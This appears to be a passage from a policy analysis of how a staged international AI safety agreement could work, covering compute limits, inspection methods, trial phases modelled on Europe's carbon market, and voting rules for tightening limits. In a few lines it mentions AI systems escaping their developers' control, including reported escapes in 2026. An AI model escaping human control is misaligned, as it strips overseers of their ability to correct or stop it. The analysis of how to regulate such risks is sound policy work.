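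Scher and Thiergart call pretraining compute a "highly imperfect proxy" for risk and note that companies with the most chips benefit from better methods too. A government that worries only about the most capable models of the day can therefore concentrate on the largest users of compute, but one that worries about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help make a bioweapon, has to monitor ever smaller computers as methods improve.

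Another approach is to limit how companies divide up their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every task its chips perform and let auditors check the log. In their example, a company cuts the share of compute it spends on making models more capable from 66 to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat, but only with more checks than their basic method includes. Better methods for developing AI would still make that 20 percent more productive each year.

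### What inspectors could check now

Two long studies examine how governments could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to design and introduce.

| Method | How it works | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Owners declare how many AI chips they have and where | Under a year |
| Inspections | Visitors count the chips in a data center | Under a year |
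| Guarded exits | Both sides monitor what enters and leaves a data center | Under two years |
| Activity signatures | Inspectors record, for example, a chip's power use during permitted work and later look for deviations | Under two years |
| Location checks | A chip's response time to known servers shows roughly where it is | Two to four years |
| Sealed devices | A tamper-proof unit beside or inside the chip records or restricts what it does | Two to five years |

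Scher and Thiergart have little confidence in these estimates, which assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They say most of the methods they studied still need years of development.

One promising idea for an early agreement uses mostly existing equipment. Inspectors would check that chips run in groups of about 128 with only slow connections to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions, but it could not exchange data fast enough to take part in a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code.

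*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could start these with relatively little preparation, but whistleblowing works only if someone in a secret project is willing to talk. The other three use security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

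The study also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 900 in two years, too few to be covered.

Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programs and having friendly experts try to defeat the equipment. The arms control cases apply well to AI here. Seismologists worked on their network for 18 years before test ban talks began, and an AI agreement would benefit from a similar head start, although its inspectors are unlikely to get that long.

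### A three-year trial at the pace of 2026

AI companies may release several new models before a pilot phase produces reliable data. Europe's carbon trial lasted 36 months, and traders waited 16 of them for reliable emissions figures. OpenAI released o3, which scored 149, less than a year after GPT-4o, which scored 127. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. At Anthropic's pace, a company would release about seven models during a three-year trial. If regulators waited as long for data as Europe's traders did, three of those models would be out before the data arrived.

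Progress has also become faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, calculated that this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At that rate, if AI could complete one-hour tasks at the start of a three-year trial, it would complete 1,000-hour tasks by the end. The analysis projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

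By November 2026, METR's researchers were finding it harder to measure the abilities that matter most for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

A trial of a particular threshold would therefore probably be out of date before it ended. Lessons about how to count chips, handle a disputed report or get inspectors into a facility would last longer, because they don't depend on what the models can do. AI also has an advantage over carbon, because computers log their own work. A regulator with access to the logs could have figures every month, instead of once a year as in Europe's trial.

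### When a failure cannot be undone

Europe's carbon trial failed in ways that governments could repair. It cost consumers and some firms money, and emissions fell less than they might have. The carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries, but governments could make up for a few million extra tonnes by tightening a later cap.

The case against AI trials is that some AI failures may be harder to reverse than failures in earlier regimes. Nobody can recall the files of a powerful AI model after thieves have copied them, and people might not regain control of a system that escapes. Organizers learn from a trial by letting things go wrong while little is at stake. If a lenient AI rule allows the disaster it was meant to prevent, there may be no binding phase in which to apply the lesson.

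A trial that goes well could also mislead. Suppose a weak rule leaves a 2 percent chance of disaster each year and a strong one 0.5 percent. The chance of three years without a disaster is 94 percent under the weak rule and 98.5 percent under the strong one. An official who at first thinks a rule is equally likely to be weak or strong will, after three years without a disaster, still see a 49 percent chance that it is weak. But a politician could easily present those three years as proof that the rule works. Near misses, such as the escapes of the summer of 2026, are more common and therefore more informative, provided companies report them.

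Supporters of trials can reply that the alternative may be no agreement at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of disaster over three years is 9 percent with no agreement, 6 percent with a lenient trial and 1.5 percent with a full rule. Holding out for the full rule is then safer than accepting the trial only if governments have more than a 40 percent chance of getting it. That would be a very optimistic estimate in late 2026, when Trump was rejecting global rules.

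The reply is weaker if the trial does little. If the trial reduces the risk only to 8.5 percent, holding out makes sense even when its chance of success is as low as 7 percent. The reply is also weaker if a trial makes a full rule less likely by letting governments say they have already acted. Larsen and colleagues consider this danger for their loss limit and judge that the benefit of having any real standard probably outweighs it. The history of GATT offers some support for that judgment, because GATT was a weak agreement that still achieved more than waiting would have.

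A temporary limit has another drawback. While it is in force, companies can keep discovering better training methods without using them, and spies can steal those methods. When it ends, companies can apply all of them at once. The discoveries resemble the unused allowances from Europe's carbon trading trial, but they can't be made to expire as the allowances could. Larsen and colleagues argue that a limit is still worthwhile unless the jump after it ends does more harm than the delay did good. They would prefer a limit that also restricts research on training methods.

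The objection that a trial could lead to irreversible harm applies mainly to trials that replace a stricter rule or encourage companies to take more risk. Having inspectors practice counting chips, as they practiced in the trial inspections of chemical plants, does neither.

### Few participants, with more to hide

An AI trial would be easier to organize than a carbon trial in one respect, because fewer participants matter. Europe's carbon market covered about 12,000 plants, and the EU's border levy at first required reports from about 200,000 importers. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, most of them in the United States and China, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* notes that India, Russia and Brazil matter much more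 for emissions than they are likely to for advanced AI. It adds that climate summits took 21 years to produce the Paris Agreement, so AI negotiators should start soon.

A trial with few participants is also fragile. A carbon market still mostly functions if a few cement works cheat, but an AI agreement between two countries ends when one of them leaves. China compared different rules across its seven regional carbon markets, but an AI trial would have too few participants for that.

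Governments may misjudge who will cooperate. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate practitioner recalls that many in the field saw China as an obstacle. China now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels.

Secrecy makes an AI trial harder. Anyone could look up a European power station's emissions, which let outsiders discover that governments had issued too many allowances. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers. Chemical companies had similar worries about inspectors, and negotiators found rules that satisfied them. But a stolen AI model is easier to use than a stolen chemical recipe, because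 the thief can run it on rented computers instead of having to build a factory.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on the share of its AI research that AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A trial could test whether rival companies would accept the same evaluators.

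AI probably differs most from carbon in how much a cheater could gain. In Europe's trial, hiding a tonne of emissions was worth about €60 at most. A government that believes a lead in AI would bring lasting military superiority might accept almost any fine, even though nobody knows whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. Scher and Thiergart therefore assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection, and they want checks that would make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

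Governments could keep the stakes of a trial low by testing a limit that no company expects to reach for a year or two. Rival governments might accept such a limit because obeying it would require them to change almost nothing. But they would also have no reason to break it. The trial could therefore show whether inspectors get access and whether the reports are consistent, but not whether either government would stop a training run it badly wanted to finish.

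## How an AI safety agreement could be staged

An AI agreement could start with a strict limit and relax it as governments learn more, or start with declarations and inspections and add a limit later. Researchers and company leaders have proposed versions of both. Most of these plans describe the stages in more detail than how governments would decide whether to move from one to the next. GATT remained provisional for 47 years because governments never had to make that kind of decision.

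### Which stage comes first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ban could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign such a treaty, so they sketch six stages.

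| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China issue a joint declaration, start tracking AI chips and fund research on verification |
| 2 | They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways to check what chips are doing |
| 4 | The full treaty takes effect |
| 5 | Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous |
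| 6 | Governments put the solutions into practice and allow its development |

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. It has no dates and no test for moving from one stage to the next, so the two governments could exchange yearly reports indefinitely. The incident channel the governments agreed on in September 2026 would be a small part of stage 2. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Washington research institute IAPS, would also introduce such a dialogue in phases, with a coordinating group above smaller groups of technical officials, industry and cybersecurity experts.

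Under Finke's plan, NATO's members and China would first cap the computation that developers may use to train a model. A new organization would then spend five years working out when it would be safe to raise the cap. If governments could not agree on the organization's conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke borrowed the idea of settling details later from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research but did not limit emissions. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, so Finke would impose the cap at the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing it.

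Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants national law first. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued in September that companies should slow improvements in their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, rejects a pause but proposes five principles for American legislation. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) summarizes them as risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a waiting period, and capability thresholds that block models unless their safety improves to match.

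After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer.

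About five months passed between Anthropic's releases of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2. A 14-day wait would take up about a tenth of an interval that long, and a 60- to 90-day wait would take up 40 to 60 percent. The experiment is useful because it can show whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research, but it has no end date and no outside judge. Legislators may also find it easier to copy the 14 days that one company has already accepted than to require 60. American AI legislation has largely stalled, although that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

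In a Safe AI Forum paper on verification between the United States and China, Shih and colleagues examine how governments could turn broad goals into specific claims that can be checked through oversight, proofs or infrastructure. They judge that the available mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing. They do not propose a limit, but their judgment implies a stage of joint technical work before any limit.

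A plan that starts with weak obligations is easier to sign, but it may never lead to stronger ones. Starting with a limit would reduce the danger sooner, but governments may not sign such a plan, and under Finke's version any government that wants the limit to end only has to wait five years.

### Five countries and a false figure

To compare the design choices, suppose five countries agree to declare and check large training runs, meaning those of at least one unit (10²⁵ operations).

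- In stage 1, which lasts a year, each country declares its AI chips and the computation that its developers used for large runs in the past year. It also reports new runs before they start. Inspectors check the declarations, and there is no limit.
- In stage 2, which lasts two years, each country may use up to 80 percent of its declared past amount every year. The agreement's inspectors publish any breach, but it has no other consequence.
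- In stage 3, the binding phase, the limit falls to 50 percent, and countries that exceed it face penalties.

One of the five, Country E, used 100 units in the past year but declares 160.

| Units a year | Honest declaration | Inflated declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Declared past use | 100 | 160 |
| Limit in stage 2 | 80 | 128 |
| Limit in stage 3 | 50 | 80 |

If Country E reported its use honestly, it would have to cut that use by a fifth in stage 2. The inflated figure lets it increase its use by 28 percent instead, and even in the binding phase it has to cut only a fifth while the others cut half. European companies had the same opportunity to inflate their figures in 2004, when officials asked them to report past emissions that nobody had measured.

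### What a stage is supposed to find out

The five governments should write down what they want to learn from each stage before it begins. Stage 1 can test measurement, such as how far the inspectors' estimates differ from the declarations. It can also test institutions, for example whether inspectors get their visas in time. Stage 2 can test whether developers change their plans when a limit affects them. If the governments leave a necessary step out of the trial, they will not find its faults until the binding phase depends on it, as happened with host-country approval for aviation's offset credits.

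One stage can't easily test everything, because testing honesty conflicts with keeping the stakes low. If a declaration has no effect on later limits, a country has no reason to lie, and inspectors get no practice at catching lies. If it does affect the limits, the country has a reason to lie and may succeed.

To test inspectors, each country could put ten false entries in its declaration and give a sealed list of them to a neutral body. If the inspectors find six of the ten, they are probably also missing about four in ten genuine errors of the same kind. But officials planting errors for practice may choose ones that are easier to find than those of a government trying to cheat. The exercise would still show whether inspectors notice a data center listed twice, and a government would lose nothing if they did.

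### Checking the past before setting a limit

Governments could accept one another's declarations, check them against outside records, or have inspectors measure everything. Scher and colleagues propose comparing declarations with several years of sales records from server manufacturers and from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei.

In the example, an H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations a year. Country E would therefore have needed about 127,000 such chips, all training large models for the whole year, to use 160 units. If the sales records show only 110,000 chips, Country E could have used at most 139 units. Country E might answer that it owns chips missing from the records, but then it would have to reveal them.

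It could also declare 127,000 chips, about 13 percent of which would not exist. If inspectors asked to see 30 declared chips, chosen at random by serial number, they would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.866³⁰).

The sales records do not show how E used its chips, since developers use chips to answer users' questions as well as to train models. The agreement could therefore set a default for countries that do not open their logs, for example that they spent 60 percent of their capacity on large training runs. Country E's figure would then be 83 units, less than the 100 it really used, so it would gain by showing inspectors its logs. The EU's border levy now works in a similar way, with high default values that encourage efficient foreign steelmakers to share their data.

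A government could still forge old logs, although it would also have to make them match electricity bills and customers' invoices. Measuring use during stage 1 would be more reliable, but developers would have a reason to train more that year to raise their country's figure, just as New Zealand's landowners cleared forest before their liability began. The agreement would then speed up the training it was meant to slow. The five countries can reduce this problem by using a year that ended before the negotiations became public.

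Checking also takes time, and AI models improve in the meantime. This is the best argument for Finke's order, which puts the limit first. A compromise would be to set a temporary limit from the sales records alone, which could be ready within months, and correct it as inspectors learn more.

### Limits that nobody owns

Country E gains from inflating its past use only because the example grants rights based on past use. Europe gave out free allowances the same way, and its manufacturers are still defending them 21 years later. The governments could remove the incentive by setting one limit for everyone, such as a rule that no developer in any of the five countries may start a single run above 30 units.

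E would then gain nothing from a false declaration, unless the negotiators based the common limit on the declarations. Suppose they set the limit at the largest run anyone had declared, and E claimed a run of 40 units when the true maximum was 30. The limit would rise to 40 for E's rivals as well as for E, which makes the lie much less attractive.

The leader would be harder to persuade to accept a common limit, because it would give up more than the others. Exporters accepted quotas in the 1962 coffee agreement because the quotas had an end date, and the United States might accept national quotas for computation for the same reason. A limit on single runs also does not limit the total, since a company could do ten runs of 29 units. The five countries would have to decide whether they are more worried about the largest models or about overall progress.

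Companies can come to treat exceptions as assets too. The draft treaty lets its technical body authorize exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, including runs above the ban's threshold. A company that has built its business on an exception will fight to keep it. If exceptions expired after a year and companies had to reapply, they would know from the start that they had no lasting claim. Yearly applications would cost money, though, and small medical companies would find them harder to afford than large AI developers would.

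### What carries over into the binding phase

Under a strict separation rule, a country could not carry unused computation from stage 2 into stage 3. Suppose the inspectors have failed to catch Country E, so its limit in stage 2 is 128 units a year, and it uses 100. After two years it has 56 unused units. If it could save them, it could use 136 units in the first year of the binding phase, whereas an honest E would have had 50. Separation would cancel the 56 units, as it cancelled the surplus from Europe's trial.

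As in Europe, the rule would hurt participants who did more than required. A country that stayed 10 units below its limit in stage 2 would get no credit for it in stage 3. Developers would also have a reason to use up whatever was left in the last months of the trial. A government could reduce this effect by setting quarterly instead of annual limits, which would leave less to use at the end.

Separation also can't undo the training of a model, which remains useful after the trial. Country E would still have whatever it trained with its extra 20 units a year, the difference between its actual use and an honest limit. The draft treaty partly addresses this by putting further training of models that existed before the agreement in a separate category, with a limit of 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁴. Developers could keep using older models but could not improve them much through further training.

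Keeping trial debts out of the binding phase is a bad idea if they come from a false declaration, because Country E would then risk nothing by lying in stage 1. But if every mistake counted later, officials would report as little as possible and argue about each correction, and the trial would produce worse data. The agreement could let countries correct their declarations without penalty for the first nine months, and after that deduct twice any excess that inspectors find from the country's future limits. Country E, which overstated its use by 60 units, would lose 120 if inspectors found the excess after the deadline. It would therefore probably correct its figure in month eight, after seeing how good the inspectors were.

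### The part that is not on trial

Some failures would be too dangerous to risk for the sake of learning, so a staged agreement needs a few rules that apply in every stage, whatever the results. Europe's carbon trial had no such rules, and once the price fell to zero, no other rule in the scheme held emissions down.

In the example, such a floor could require governments to report within three days any model that escapes its developer's control. It could also require an outside safety test before any run above 100 units. Neither rule depends on past use, so E's false figure would not affect them.

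A simpler floor would be each country's existing laws, which the agreement would forbid members from weakening during the trial. This reverses GATT's clause on existing legislation, which protected old laws that were weaker than the agreement. Amodei takes a similar position on American law, writing that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Companies that comply should also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

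Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Any floor could be inadequate too, because governments that must all agree on it will tend to choose what they already do. Companies may then cite it as proof that they are safe. A demanding floor, however, makes joining harder. Country E might refuse to sign if it had to accept outside safety tests from the first day, and its developers would then face no rules.

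A three-day reporting rule is a reasonable start because it requires almost nothing of developers unless something goes wrong. A required safety test would be worth a longer negotiation.

### Who decides that a stage has worked

Governments tend to judge their own trials successful, and China's ministries sometimes gave a policy credit for a test county's good luck. The five countries could guard against this by agreeing on criteria for success before stage 1 starts. For example, they could require inspectors to produce estimates within 10 percent of each declaration, reach any declared site within 48 hours, and find at least eight of the ten planted errors.

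Deciding when a stage has made AI safe enough is much harder. Finke rated seven possible conditions for relaxing a limit by their accuracy, meaning how well they reflect the real danger, and their verifiability, meaning how easily everyone can tell that developers or governments have met them.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
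| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A party withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

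No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. The absence of incidents is easy to check, but Finke notes that someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause one. Progress on safety is closer to what governments care about, but a test can mislead. Finke cites a developer that paid people to spend about 3,000 hours trying to make its system produce harmful answers. Nobody found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. If passing the private test had been the agreed condition, governments would have relaxed the limit too early.

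A country may also want the trial to fail. If stage 3 begins only when all five countries meet the criteria, Country E can keep the weaker limit just by not correcting its declaration. Applying the consequences to each country separately is safer. Country E would then join the other four in stage 3, with a limit based on the inspectors' estimate of its past use.

This requires a judge that E can't overrule. The draft treaty leaves most decisions to a council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus. The council must approve every inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote against it.

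A panel of experts could judge instead, but they might weigh the risks differently from governments. For example, experts might worry most about rogue AI and a government about unemployment. Finke thinks governments would see such a panel as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join the agreement, so in that plan the new organization only proposes conditions and the parties decide.

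Companies know the most, but they also have the most to gain from a lenient verdict. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei's plan partly addresses this concern because it would let government agencies or licensed outside testers block a model.

In the example, an independent inspectorate could reasonably publish whether each country had met the criteria, while the governments decide what to do about it. The inspectorate could not force E to accept a lower limit, but E would have to explain publicly why it rejected the figure. If the evidence included commercial or military secrets, the inspectors might have to release only the verdict and the size of the error.

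### Ending a stage by date or by event

If a pilot phase ends on a fixed date, nobody can argue about whether the date has arrived. Europe's carbon trading trial ended on schedule despite its surplus of allowances. But a date set for an AI agreement could fall much too early or too late, because nobody can reliably predict when models will gain dangerous abilities.

The alternative is to end a stage when AI reaches a certain ability, such as doing most of the work of an AI researcher. Amodei's waiting period combines the two, since it is triggered by a more capable model and lasts a set number of days. The main difficulty with using an event is that somebody has to recognize it. A developer could hold back a model's results on the test, and Country E, which benefits from the weak stage, would have little reason to report that its own model had passed. The event might also never occur, and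 the weak stage would then continue indefinitely.

The five countries could end stage 1 after a year or when any model passes the agreed test, whichever comes first. The one-year limit would end the stage even if nobody reported that a model had passed, and the test would end it sooner if a year proved too long. If a model passed in the fourth month, the inspectors might not yet have studied Country E's logs. E would then start stage 2 with the default figure of 83 units until it proved that it had used more, so an early end would not reward it for cooperating slowly.

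The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the training thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either the United States or China could end it by refusing. This protects governments from an official who overreacts, but it also means an emergency limit that hurt one of the two most powerful members would last only a month.

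### What happens if nobody agrees

At the end of stage 2, the agreement could lapse, continue unchanged or tighten automatically. Finke's plan is closer to lapse, because the parties would have to agree to an extension. The draft treaty continues by default, even with a review conference every three years, because it has unlimited duration and requires consensus for changes. That suits a treaty that is strict from the beginning. But if the United States and China used the same clause for stage 2 of the six, either of them could keep the agreement there indefinitely.

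Extending a limit on AI training compute unchanged makes it less strict over time, because training methods keep improving. If training efficiency tripled every year, governments would have to cut the limit by two thirds each year to keep it equally strict.

Making tightening the default can greatly increase the chance that it happens. Suppose each of the five countries independently has a 20 percent chance of preferring the weak rule of stage 2 to the strict rule of stage 3. If tightening needs a unanimous vote, all five must prefer the strict rule, so the chance of tightening is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If tightening is automatic unless all five vote to stop it, the chance that they stop it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent.

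| Rule at the end of stage 2 | Chance that the strict rule takes effect |
|---|---|
| Continues unless all five vote to tighten | 33 percent |
| Tightens unless all five vote to stop it | 99.97 percent |
| Tightens unless at least four vote to stop it | 99.3 percent |
| Tightens unless at least three vote to stop it | 94.2 percent |

Country E, which gained the most from the weak rule, could keep that rule on its own under the first arrangement but would need the support of all four other countries under the second. Under the same assumptions but with only two parties, such as the United States and China, a vote to tighten would have a 64 percent chance of passing, and there would be a 4 percent chance that the two agree to stop automatic tightening.

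Automatic tightening commits governments to a rule before they have seen the trial's results. If stage 2 showed that the strict limit was unworkable, a single country could still force everyone to apply it. The last two rows of the table suggest letting three or four countries together stop the change. This would let governments correct a mistake, though it would make the tightening slightly less certain. Governments that negotiated aviation's baseline in 2022 were glad to have both the strict default and the freedom to depart from it.

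The odds are different if the agreement lapses unless all five countries renew it, because a country that wants no agreement then only has to do nothing. If each country independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting no agreement, all five would renew with a probability of 59 percent.

These figures hold only if countries decide independently, but the same lobbying or frightening incident may influence all of them. If the five always thought alike, each of the first four rules would produce the strict limit 80 percent of the time. Countries also bargain, so one that dislikes the strict limit might accept it in exchange for something such as access to chips.

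The arithmetic also leaves out withdrawal. Under automatic tightening, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one country ends up with a rule it doesn't want. If every such country leaves, and any departure ends the agreement, the strict rule survives only 33 percent of the time, the same as with a vote. That outcome is worse than voting, because a failed vote would have kept the weak rule and a collapse leaves no rule at all. If only half of the reluctant countries leave, the strict rule survives 59 percent of the time.

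The proposals treat withdrawal differently. Finke suggests four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about four months, so members could respond in time if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. That is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. A government determined to leave might ignore this condition, but its allies and suppliers would then have a clear reason to act against it.

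Harsh terms for leaving, or a strict rule that takes effect automatically, may also keep countries from joining. If the clause gave each of the five a 10 percent chance of refusing to sign, there would be a 59 percent chance that all five sign. Multiplying that by the 59 percent chance that nobody leaves later gives the strict rule about a 35 percent chance of surviving, hardly better than the 33 percent for an ordinary vote.

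Governments could make refusal less likely by tightening the limit in smaller steps. In the example, it could fall from 80 percent of past use to 70, 60 and 50 percent over three years. Each country could also be allowed to postpone one step by six months if it published its reasons. These concessions would delay the full limit by two years or more, and developers would keep training models and improving their methods in the meantime. Governments should therefore make them only for a country whose absence would defeat the agreement.
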